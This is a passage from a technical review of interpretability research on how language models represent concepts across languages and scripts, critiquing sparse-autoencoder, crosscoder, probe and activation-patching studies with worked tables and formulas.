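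They then collected the tokens on which each feature reached at least 70% of its maximum strength. A feature counted as English or Japanese if more than 90% of those activations were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They also scored how closely related the tokens' meanings were by grouping tokens with similar embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer). The score is near 1 when different tokens fall into one group and near 0 when they have little in common.

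At layer 14 of the largest model, the results fell into three stages:

| Training tokens seen by the model | Mixed features | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | Most | Fire on unrelated tokens in both languages |
| 400 million to 4 billion | Falling sharply | Fire on related words in one language, such as "give", "gave" and "given" |
| Over 4 billion | Rising again | Fire on related words in both, such as "assign" and its Japanese equivalent |

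Inaba and colleagues conclude that models first learn each language separately and then align them. The later rise in alignment was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models.

The high score for related meanings supports this reading, but they measured it separately from the share of mixed features, so a high average over all features could come largely from the monolingual ones. The two mixed features they show from the final model scored 0.85 and 0.62, so at least some mixed features also grouped related meanings.

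### Does a new dictionary at each stage matter?

Because each checkpoint has its own separately trained dictionary, the study can't show an English "assign" feature becoming bilingual, only that later dictionaries contain a larger share of mixed features. Matching individual features between checkpoints would be unreliable anyway, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can learn different features when only the random seed changes. Chance should matter less for a proportion over thousands of features, though the study doesn't report how much that proportion varies between seeds.

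The more serious problem is that the dictionary stays the same size while the model learns more concepts. Suppose a model shares all its concepts between English and Japanese from the start. Early in training, 10,000 concepts are common enough to need a feature, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has room for separate English and Japanese versions of each. Later, 30,000 concepts are common enough, and the dictionary has room for little more than one feature per concept. The share of mixed features rises from almost none to almost all, although the model shares its concepts equally at both points. The same effect could make larger models look more bilingual, as in the comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model.

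This explanation predicts a steady rise, so it doesn't account for the earlier fall from mixed to monolingual features. The fall fits a model that begins with little organization and first learns which words go together within each language.

The dictionaries may also fit some checkpoints better than others. Inaba and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model's dictionaries by testing only its final checkpoint. They rescaled every activation to the same length, so changes in overall size can't explain the differences, but the early dictionaries may still have been poorly trained. This could account for some of the incoherent mixed features from the first stage.

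Their last experiment doesn't depend on comparing dictionaries. They ran the same text through the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model and a checkpoint saved about 40 billion tokens into training. They then rebuilt part of the finished model's layer-14 activation from 5,000 features of one type, scaled it to a tenth of its strength, and added it to the checkpoint's activation.

| Features added | Perplexity on both languages | English to Japanese (COMET) | Japanese to English (COMET) |
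|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.43 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 22.28 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 22.17 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Mixed | 21.96 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

Mixed features helped most, except on translation into English, where they tied with the Japanese features. They also beat each language's own features on text in that language, so their advantage doesn't come only from being useful in both languages. But the improvements are small, and the researchers matched the sets by number of features, not by how often the features fire. If mixed features fire more often, they would add more of the finished model's activation, and that alone could make them help more.

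Repeating the measurement with several dictionary sizes at each checkpoint would test the capacity explanation. If the share of mixed features fell and rose at the same points in training with 8,000 features as with 130,000, too small a dictionary would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also train one dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints, then follow a single feature across training to see whether it starts firing in the second language.

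## Do features divide by meaning, by language or by script?

A feature that fires only on Korean text may respond to the Korean language, to the Korean alphabet, or to the tokens that a tokenizer makes from Korean letters. Parallel text can't separate these possibilities, because an English sentence and its Korean translation have the same meaning but differ at once in vocabulary, grammar, alphabet and tokens, and usually in how much similar text the model saw in training. Even English and French, which use the same alphabet, have mostly different words and so mostly different tokens.

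Serbian speakers write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other. "Knjiga" and "књига" are the same word, meaning "book". A program can therefore rewrite a whole sentence in the other script while keeping the language, words, word order and meaning the same. The tokens still change with the letters, so the comparison separates script from language but not from tokenization.

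### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features that fire on the same Serbian text in its two scripts, using five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test set had 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all written in English and in both Serbian scripts. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and each had 65,536 features. At three or four layers of each model, Karne recorded which features fired on the last token of each sentence. Overlap is again the number of features that fire on both sentences divided by the number that fire on either.

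On average, the same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. If both sentences in a pair activate the same number of features, they share about 73% of them when the sentence is the same and 44% when the sentences are unrelated. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other had an overlap of 0.47. Such a pair is unlikely to have appeared together in the training text, so memorized transliterations are a poor explanation for the overlap.

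Karne concludes that changing the script affects the features less than rewording the sentence does, which holds for the three larger models but not for the two smallest.

| Model | Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | Serbian paraphrase, one script | Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
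| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the 270M model, a Serbian sentence had about as much in common with its transliteration (0.50) as with an unrelated sentence in the same script (0.49 in Latin, 0.47 in Cyrillic).

The rise with model size could come from the dictionaries, since a dictionary of fixed size may have less room for separate Latin and Cyrillic versions of a concept in a larger model. L0, the number of active features, is a bigger unknown because the overlap between any two sentences depends on it. Karne chose the "medium" setting for every model and doesn't report how many features it left active.

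The gap between English paraphrases and unrelated English sentences stayed between 0.27 and 0.30 at every model size, while the same gap in Latin-script Serbian grew from 0.10 to 0.29 as the models got larger. This comparison is a partial check on why the Serbian gap grew. A change in L0 or in spare room should have moved the English gap too, so the more likely reason is that the larger models know Serbian better.

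Recording only the last token also narrows what the study tests. If a sentence ends in a full stop, that token is identical in both scripts, and only the text before it differs. The features active on that token reflect information from the whole sentence. The study doesn't test whether a plural feature fires on both spellings of a noun in the middle of a sentence.

### Changing script, wording and language separately

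Karne's follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, added Russian and used 300 professionally translated sentences, with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. It covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20.

| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
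| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |

English and Russian sentences with the same meaning overlapped by 0.39 on average, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, while unrelated English and Russian sentences overlapped by 0.13. About 22 features fired on each sentence's last token at layer 31. With that many features, an overlap of 0.39 means a pair shares about 12 and an overlap of 0.13 means it shares about 5. Sentences with the same meaning therefore share roughly seven more features than unrelated ones.

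Serbian and Russian are both Slavic languages, and 0.50 may be high for that reason. Two unrelated languages in one script might overlap less.

Karne also repeated the comparison with dictionaries 16 times as large, with a higher L0, and on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. The rows stayed in the same order, but overlap was lower throughout in the larger dictionaries, and the script figure for Llama was 0.48 instead of 0.73. Feature splitting by language or script could explain some of the drop in the larger dictionaries, but splitting by topic would also lower overlap. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the models than any single percentage.

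### Why features miss Cyrillic more often than Latin

The study also measured how often features with content labels miss a concept in Serbian. At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, they missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as an English paraphrase. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, the ratio was about nine. The miss rate also differs between the two Serbian scripts, as shown here for the 27B model.

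| Layer | Missed, English paraphrase | Missed, Serbian in Latin | Missed, Serbian in Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A layer 40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

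Poor labels explain part of what looks like a missed concept. Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly fit the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but it at least partly fit the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian version. The sentence isn't about emergency preparedness, so this doesn't show that the feature missed that concept in Serbian. The check had a single annotator, who could see which script the feature had missed, so the 58% is approximate.

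Bad labels can't explain the gap between the scripts, however, because the feature, its label and the sentence are the same in both columns. The gap also appeared when Karne dropped the label filter and counted every feature that fired on both the English and the Russian.

For absorption to occur, a narrower feature would have to fire in place of the general one on Cyrillic Serbian. That feature would have to be specific to Cyrillic Serbian, because one covering all Cyrillic text would also silence the general feature on Russian, and Karne kept only features that fired on the Russian paraphrase. Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of web pages, and the study cites an estimate that about 30% of Serbian usage is Cyrillic. If the dictionary's training text had similar proportions, a concept would have to occur on roughly one token in ten of Cyrillic Serbian to get its own feature among 16,384,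 and "Olympic athletes" is far less common than that.

So absorption is even less likely to explain the gap between the scripts than to explain the misses in Serbian generally. The larger dictionaries would be a better place to look for absorption, but Karne used them only to compare overlap, not to measure misses.

The most plausible remaining cause is that the model represents the content more weakly in Cyrillic, as it may for Serbian in general, so activations fall below the features' thresholds. At layer 31, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, so a uniform 40% drop in strength would silence about half of the active features. When a feature doesn't fire in Cyrillic, the model may therefore be using the same direction less strongly rather than using a separate concept for that script.

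The gap between the scripts also widens with depth, from almost nothing at layer 16 to a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53, and it widens in the 12B and 1B models too. The dictionaries were the same size at every layer and had similar L0, which suggests that the widening comes from the model rather than the dictionaries. Some divergence near the output would be expected, because the model has to choose a script there.

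How often the model saw each form probably matters more than the alphabet. At layer 53 the features missed Russian, which is also written in Cyrillic, 15.4% of the time, less often than Serbian in Latin letters. The selection favored Russian, but the order of the miss rates also matches how common each form is on the web.

Tokenization is harder to rule out. The Gemma tokenizer uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Cyrillic Serbian, 2.0 for the identical text in Latin letters and 1.2 for English. Across the 300 sentences, the difference in token count between the scripts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne concludes that tokenization isn't an important cause. The result does make sentence length an unlikely cause, but two versions can have the same number of tokens and still be made of entirely different ones, some much rarer in the model's training data. Splitting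 the same Latin-script sentence into different tokens would test the effect of tokenization without changing the letters, but neither Serbian study tried this.

### Language features that follow the script

Features that mark a language behave differently when the script changes. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* used transliteration software to rewrite parallel sentences in Latin letters from nine languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Korean. It then compared the language-specific features that SAE-LAPE, an entropy method, found in the original text with those it found in the romanized text. It used EleutherAI's dictionaries for Llama models and Gemma Scope for Gemma 2.

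The lists for a language written in its own script and in Latin letters typically overlapped by less than 0.3. Romanized text hardly activated the English features either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for dictionary features stayed low at every layer. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which translate romanized text fairly well, so it wasn't simply due to the models failing to understand the text.

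The claim in the paper's title is broad, but its evidence from dictionaries covers only the features that SAE-LAPE selects, which almost never represent specific concepts. Suppose a model has one shared direction for bridges, a marker for Hindi in Devanagari and another for Hindi in Latin script. SAE-LAPE's lists for the two scripts would contain only the markers and would not overlap.

The method's 10% cutoff can also make two lists look more different than the features are. A feature that fires on 11% of Hindi tokens in Devanagari and 9% of those in Latin letters appears on only one list.

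Romanized text is also mostly artificial. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* points out that models rarely encounter it, so romanizing changes both the script and how natural the text is. Serbian speakers, however, write in both Cyrillic and Latin script. This difference, together with the choice of features, could explain why the overlap was 0.73 for Serbian but below 0.3 for romanized text, so the studies need not contradict each other.

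A second experiment shuffled the words within each sentence. Most language features survived, and the overlap was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic. A language marker should behave this way, since shuffled Thai is still recognizably Thai. Several languages in Latin script kept fewer of their dictionary features, perhaps because Latin letters alone don't identify the language and the features relied partly on which words were adjacent.

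The study's causal tests used raw neurons instead of dictionary features. Replacing the activations of neurons that the study had linked only to Hindi in its native script with their average values from English text made Llama 3.2 1B switch to writing fluent English. This fits the idea of a marker that selects the output language, but it doesn't show whether ablating the script-bound dictionary features would have the same effect.

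### Shared features for full stops and final answers

High overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* gave five models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, it kept the problems the model solved in all six languages and trained TopK dictionaries on the model's worked solutions. Each dictionary had about 8,000 to 12,000 features, with 128 active per token. The paper measured sharing as the fraction of those 128 features that were active in two languages at the same distance from the end of the solution. This fraction was 87% to 96% in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the layer, and 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B.

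The researchers then looked at the most consistently shared features in four of the models, choosing from those active in at least four languages on the last token before the answer block. Of the nine they list, six fire on punctuation where the solution reaches its answer. One fires on the word or mark that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish. The other two respond to the start of a reasoning step or to a change of format.

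A feature for "the answer comes next" is shared across languages and may be useful to the model. But it fires whether the problem is about jewels or somebody's age, so we can't use it to tell whether the model has one concept of either. The audit looked at the last token, where such features were likely to rank highest, so it doesn't show that all shared features are like this. It does show that a feature that responds to a full stop can pass a rule requiring activity in four of six languages.

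A control experiment gives a better idea of how much of the sharing concerns content. The researchers replaced the values of the shared features in one language's solution with values from another language's solution, either to the same problem or to a different one, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. At layer 29 of Qwen3 4B, values from a different problem caused more disruption per feature than values from the same problem (0.0114 against 0.0088), so some of the shared features carried information about the problem. At layer 21 of Gemma, they caused slightly less (0.0081 against 0.0088). The researchers attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features whatever the problem is. Its very high score is therefore poor evidence of shared mathematical concepts.

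The amount of sharing also changed when only the dictionary's training objective changed. The researchers trained a second dictionary for each layer, with the same size and the same number of active features, and added a term that rewards similar feature activity on solutions to the same problem in any language. At layer 20 of Phi-3-mini, the shared fraction rose from 16% to 39%, although the model was the same. More sharing didn't reliably make the features interchangeable. With the new dictionaries, swapping feature values between languages became more disruptive per shared feature at all 16 Gemma layers.

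The differences between models are also uncertain because the dictionaries were trained on very unequal amounts of data. The totals work out to about 46,000 activation vectors per layer for Llama and 59,000 for Phi, the two models with the least sharing, and between 120,000 and 390,000 for the other three. The paper suggests that architecture matters more than size, but poorly trained dictionaries could produce some of the difference in sharing.

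The Serbian studies also read features at the end of a text, where features that mark sentence endings are likely to fire. Their comparison with unrelated sentences mostly controls for this, because the same features are likely to fire at the end of those sentences too.

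## What test could show that a model holds one shared concept?

Suppose a token expresses a concept, such as plural number, in language $\ell$, and write its activation as

$$x = s\,c_\ell + m_\ell + r$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the model's direction for the concept in that language, $s$ is how strongly the concept is present, $m_\ell$ is the language marker and $r$ is everything else on the token. There are three hypotheses about how $c_\ell$ changes between languages:

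- One direction: $c_\ell$ is the same vector $c$ in every language.
- A common direction plus an offset: $c_\ell = c + o_\ell$, where the offset $o_\ell$ appears only when this concept occurs in this language.
- Separate directions: the vectors for different languages have nothing in common.

An offset that came with every French word, whatever its meaning, would be part of the French marker, which a model with one direction per concept can also have. If $c$ has length 1 and the offsets have length 1/3 and are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another, the directions for any two languages have a cosine of 0.9. Longer offsets bring the cosine closer to zero, so the offset hypothesis covers everything between the other two hypotheses. A model could also share one direction across languages for a landmark but use a separate one in each language for a preposition, so a test's result applies only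 to the concept, layer and languages tested.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, using a cosine of 0.9 for the offset hypothesis.

| Test | One direction | Common direction plus offset | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count shared features at several sizes, L0 values and seeds | variants depend on the settings | one feature in small dictionaries, variants in large ones | variants wherever the dictionary has room |
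| Measure the general feature's recall in each language | high, except where narrower features replace it | high, except where narrower features replace it | high in one language only |
| Probe with $k$ features at a time | one feature, or several after a split | one feature, or several after a split | one feature per language |
| Compare the variants' decoder directions, with language markers removed | cosine near 1 | cosine near 0.9 | cosine near 0 |
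| Ablate the general feature and its variants together | damage in every language | damage in every language | damage in every language |
| Remove the English direction from French activations | French loses the concept | French keeps about 19% of its strength | French keeps all of it |
| Train a probe in English, test it in French | same accuracy | slightly lower accuracy | chance |
| Patch in a concept averaged over several languages | works at least as well as one language | works, probably better than one language | works badly |
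| Train a crosscoder on parallel text | one feature, same direction in each language | one feature, similar directions | one feature, unrelated directions |
| Match features that fire on the same translated sentences | close matches | close matches | close matches |

Joint ablation and matching by firing pattern give the same result under all three hypotheses, but they are useful checks on the other tests.

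### Tests inside the dictionary

Andrylie and colleagues counted 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, using one dictionary per layer. Repeating the count with other dictionary sizes, L0 values and seeds would show how much of that number comes from the dictionary. If a concept has separate directions, its variants should reappear with every seed once the dictionary is large enough, and a small dictionary that merges them should reconstruct the concept badly. Counting features is less useful for distinguishing one direction from a common direction plus an offset, because both can produce a single feature in a small dictionary and variants in a large one.

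If the general feature has low recall in Thai, it misses many Thai tokens that express the concept. A narrower feature may have absorbed the concept's direction in Thai, the model may represent the concept weakly in Thai, or Thai may have its own direction for it. To tell these apart, a researcher can average the activations of Thai tokens that express the concept and subtract the average for similar Thai tokens that don't. The part of the activations that marks text as Thai is in both averages, so it cancels. The researcher then compares the remaining vector with the general feature's decoder direction.

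| Cause of low recall in Thai | Length of the vector | Cosine with the general feature |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | about the same as in English | high |
| Weak representation | shorter than in English | high |
| Separate direction | about the same as in English | low |

Probes restricted to $k$ features can find language-specific variants of a general feature, but with many languages, the researcher has to calculate F1 separately for each one. Suppose a concept appears equally often in 20 languages, and the general feature detects it perfectly in 19 of them but never fires in the last. Its overall recall is 95% and its F1 is 0.974, so adding a variant that perfectly covers the last language raises F1 by only 0.026. That is less than the 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues required to count a feature as part of a split. In the last language alone, adding the variant raises F1 from 0 to 1.

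Once the researcher has a list of variants, their decoder directions can help distinguish a folded dictionary from a real difference between languages. Both can give French and English features a cosine of 0.9, as an earlier section showed. The researcher can average each language's activations on text without the concept, then project the differences between these averages out of every decoder direction. If the dictionary folded the language markers into one bridge direction, the cosine rises to 1. If the model has an offset, the cosine stays near 0.9, unless the offset points the same way as the markers. Hedging and a wrong L0 also distort decoder directions, so in a very small or very sparse dictionary, a cosine below 1 is weaker evidence of an offset.

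Ablating the general feature and all its variants together tests whether the list of features is complete. If the model still handles the concept in Korean, the list is missing a Korean feature. A more informative test is to estimate the concept's direction from English text alone and remove it from French activations. The share of the concept that remains in French depends on the cosine between the English and French directions. None remains at a cosine of 1, 19% remains at 0.9, and all of it remains at 0. Brinkmann and colleagues ablated groups of features, which is a different test because a group can contain several directions.

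### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

A linear probe doesn't need a dictionary, so neither splitting nor absorption can affect it. A researcher could train a probe to separate plural from singular nouns in English, then test it on French. Suppose the average scores of plural and singular nouns are four standard deviations apart, and that the noise is the same in every direction. Accuracy then depends on the cosine between the two languages' directions as follows:

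| Cosine | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in French |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Probe accuracy can rule out separate directions, but it can barely distinguish one shared direction from a shared direction plus a small offset. Comparing the directions of probes trained separately in each language is more sensitive. Even two probes trained on different English sentences won't match perfectly, so their cosine similarity sets the upper limit for the comparison.

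A shared direction can also fail this test. If the French marker raises every French score by four standard deviations, the probe classifies almost every French noun as plural and its accuracy falls to about 51%, even though plural and singular nouns are as far apart as before. Setting the threshold separately for each language corrects for this shift.

High accuracy can also come from unbalanced labels. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (*CHRONOLENS*, 2026) trained probes on language models' activations for parliamentary text in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. Their probes for speech acts, such as asking a question, were 95% to 97% accurate, but 84% to 96% of the examples belonged to the largest class. These probes beat identical ones trained on shuffled labels by only 5 to 21 percentage points.

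The closest published result on transfer between languages comes from Whisper, a model that transcribes and translates speech. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) describes probes trained on half of a story in one language, such as English, and tested on the other half in French and Chinese. The probes transferred, particularly in the later layers of Whisper's audio encoder. Because the probes used speech features, this result is only weak evidence about whether a text model shares concepts such as plural number.

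Even perfect transfer of a probe between languages would show only that the same information can be read out in the same way in both. The model might not use that information. Brinkmann and colleagues found features that strongly affected a probe but had no comparable effect on generated text. A probe for plurals could also be detecting something that accompanies them, such as a number word earlier in the sentence.

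### Moving a concept from one language into another

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. In a pair of prompts, the first might ask for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and the second for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the model's run on the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs.

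| Layer patched | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The last token carries the output language before it carries the concept, and a patch between those two points changes the output language but not the concept. This could happen in a model that stores concept and language independently, but also in one that stores "the German word for book" as a single unit and has a separate translation process for each pair of languages.

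To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues patched the token of the word itself, at a chosen layer and every later one. They replaced its activations with an average over several prompts that contained the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If every language uses the direction $c$, the average over $k$ languages keeps it intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c + m_i) = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i$$

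If each language has its own direction for a concept, the average across five languages is a mixture of five weakened directions, and a process for translating French into Chinese should work poorly with it. Instead, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the average than with a patch from a single German prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages didn't help, so the gain came from using several languages. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

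They compare the gain to a majority vote. For example, German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but averaging it with the Dutch, Spanish and Russian words for "castle" would favor the castle meaning.

The result is strong evidence against fully separate directions, but the offset hypothesis predicts the same gain. Suppose the language offsets are a third as long as the shared component and perpendicular to it and to each other. The concept's direction in another language then has a cosine of 0.9 with its direction in French. Averaging over five such languages shrinks the combined offset and raises the cosine to 0.94. Dumas and colleagues compared only complete independence with complete entanglement, and they acknowledge that finer probing could reveal subtler entanglement.

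The translation test also has a flaw. Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five averaged input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the Chinese word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers patched averaged activations into a prompt asking for a definition and compared the result with dictionary definitions. For definitions in French, none of the averaged prompts contained the French word, yet the patched model wrote definitions about as good as when it saw the word directly. The concepts were simple and easy to picture, so the result may not extend to abstract concepts or to words with no close translation.

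Harrasse and colleagues tried the reverse, changing the language while leaving the concept alone. They switched off the late-layer features for one language and added those for another, which they took from translated prompts. The answer in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words. We would expect this if the language marker is separate from the concept, although a higher rank doesn't mean that the model would have written the word.

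Another test looks at individual neurons, so it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that some neurons came to respond to the same concepts in several languages during training, mostly in the middle layers, and that manipulating them changed the generated text. This is evidence that the languages share part of a concept's representation, but a neuron that responds in two languages doesn't show that the rest of the concept's direction is the same in both.

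### What a successful patch carries

A patch copies the whole activation, so it can improve the output without transferring the concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* tested for this by copying the last-token activation from a run where Gemma 3 4B translated a sentence well into a run where it translated the same sentence badly. The controls were an activation from a different sentence and an average over many sentences.

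When only the good run was translating into English, patching at layer 16 made the model switch to English. The translation's score for character overlap with the English reference rose by about 28.5 points, whether the activation came from the same sentence or a different one. The patch had transferred an instruction to write English, and the sentence's content made no measurable contribution. From layer 17, same-sentence and different-sentence activations had different effects. In pairs where both runs had the same output language, an activation from the same sentence raised the score by 1.8 points, and one from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4.

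A reading test with four answer options showed a larger gap. It used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Patching from the correct run at layer 17 raised accuracy to 71%, while patching from a different question left it near chance, at 26%. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, with English first and content next, though the stages overlapped more in Llama.

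The reading result doesn't show that the model has a shared representation of the passage. The patch goes in just before the model answers with A, B, C or D, and those letters are the same in every language, so the patch may carry only the chosen letter. The translation result is slightly stronger evidence, but both runs were about to write in the same language, so the activation may already have held some of the words to write.

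This problem affects Dumas and colleagues' experiments less because the model had to produce a specific word that the second prompt didn't contain. A general instruction to translate well couldn't have supplied "book".

### Crosscoders: one feature, several decoders

Two dictionaries trained separately on French and English have no fixed correspondence between their features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single set of features with a separate encoder and decoder for each language. It adds the encoders' results together to get one strength per feature, $f_j$, and each language's decoder then uses those strengths to rebuild that language's activation:

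$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\ell} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

In a crosscoder with a decoder vector for each language, a feature that matters only in French should have a long French vector and an English one near zero. If both are long, the feature is useful in both languages, but the languages may not share a direction. Suppose the model has separate, perpendicular plural directions for French and English. On parallel text, one crosscoder feature can fire on every plural and add the French direction to the French reconstruction and the English direction to the English one. Both decoder vectors are long, so the feature looks shared unless you also check the cosine between them, which is near zero.

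Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the sparsity penalty can also produce the opposite error. They compared the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, not languages, but the same mathematics applies. An L1 crosscoder charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors:

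$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_\ell \lVert d_j^{\ell} \rVert$$

Suppose a feature has strength $a$ in one language and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $p$. Minimizing $(a-p)^2 + \lambda p$ gives $p = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a concept with strength 1 in English and 0.3 in Thai gets decoder contributions of 0.85 and 0.15, so the ratio between the languages grows from 3.3 to 5.7. If the Thai strength were 0.15, the Thai decoder vector would shrink to zero and the concept would look specific to English, even though the model uses the same direction in both languages. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It would mostly affect languages in which the model represents concepts weakly, which may include Serbian in Cyrillic.

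They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder reconstructs a shared concept from different features in each model. In the language case, one feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs the same L1 penalty as a French feature and an English feature with one such vector each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. A TopK limit does, because the shared version uses one active feature instead of two.

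To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems to belong only to the chat model and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the original model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. A high ratio points to shrinkage when they fit the reconstruction error instead of the activations, and to decoupling when they fit the reconstruction.

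In an L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0, most of the seemingly chat-only features passed. These results come only from the middle layers of small models, so the proportions may differ in other layers or larger models.

### Classifying crosscoder features by language

Bhatia and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on five languages to measure how parliamentary speech has changed since 1803. They chose BatchTopK because an L1 penalty can make shared features look specific. They classify each feature by the lengths of its five decoder vectors. A feature is shared if the longest is at most four times the shortest, and specific if the longest is at least four times the second longest. Features with negligible vectors count as inactive, and the rest are mixed.

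| English | German | Italian | Polish | Turkish | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | shared |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | shared |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | mixed |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | specific |

With a ratio of 4, a feature can be more than three times as strong in English as elsewhere and still count as shared, while one that is weak only in Turkish doesn't. Bhatia and colleagues also calculate the classes with ratios of 2, 3, 6 and 8 to see whether their conclusions depend on this choice.

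They then correct the classes with a check based on Minder and colleagues' check. If a language-specific feature's direction also explains part of the reconstruction or the error in another language, they relabel the feature as shared. As a control, they also train a second crosscoder on data with the languages mixed up. They interpret the split between shared and language-specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many language-specific features as the control.

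These controls matter because the sentences aren't translations. Each training example combines five sentences, one per language, with similar lengths and broad policy topics. Even if the model has one plural direction for all five languages, the number of plurals in the English sentence barely predicts the number in the unrelated German one. A feature that tracks English plurals therefore doesn't help reconstruct the German activation, so its German decoder vector stays short and the rule classifies it as specific to English. The crosscoder with mixed-up languages has the same problem, so comparing the two partly controls for it. A crosscoder that tests for shared concepts should be trained on parallel text, preferably with activations averaged over each sentence, because translations don't line up token by token.

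Crosscoders can also follow features during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared checkpoints of the multilingual language model BLOOM, reports that an early checkpoint had a separate English feature for main verbs, while the features that worked across languages mostly responded to punctuation. Later checkpoints had cross-lingual features for meanings such as "boss", and then for more complex grammatical patterns. Inaba and colleagues saw a similar progression, but they trained a new dictionary for every checkpoint. A crosscoder uses a common set of features for the checkpoints it compares, so a change in dictionary is a less likely explanation for the progression.

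### Separate models as a control

Features that fire on the same translated sentences may correspond in meaning without being the same unit in the model. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed an experiment in which they can't be the same unit. They plan to use Goldfish, a collection of single-language models that have the same architecture but share no parameters. They would train an SAE on every layer of each model, run the FLORES-200 translations through them, and pair the features of two models one to one to maximize the total correlation between paired features. The publication is a research plan and reports no results.

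Scores that measure whether separately trained models learn similar features would also be a useful baseline for multilingual models. A researcher could train separate dictionaries on a multilingual model's French and English activations and match their features in the same way. If the features matched no better than those of a French-only and an English-only model, the result would be no evidence that the multilingual model shares anything between the two languages. A better match could suggest sharing, though names and numbers that use the same tokens in both languages could explain some of it.

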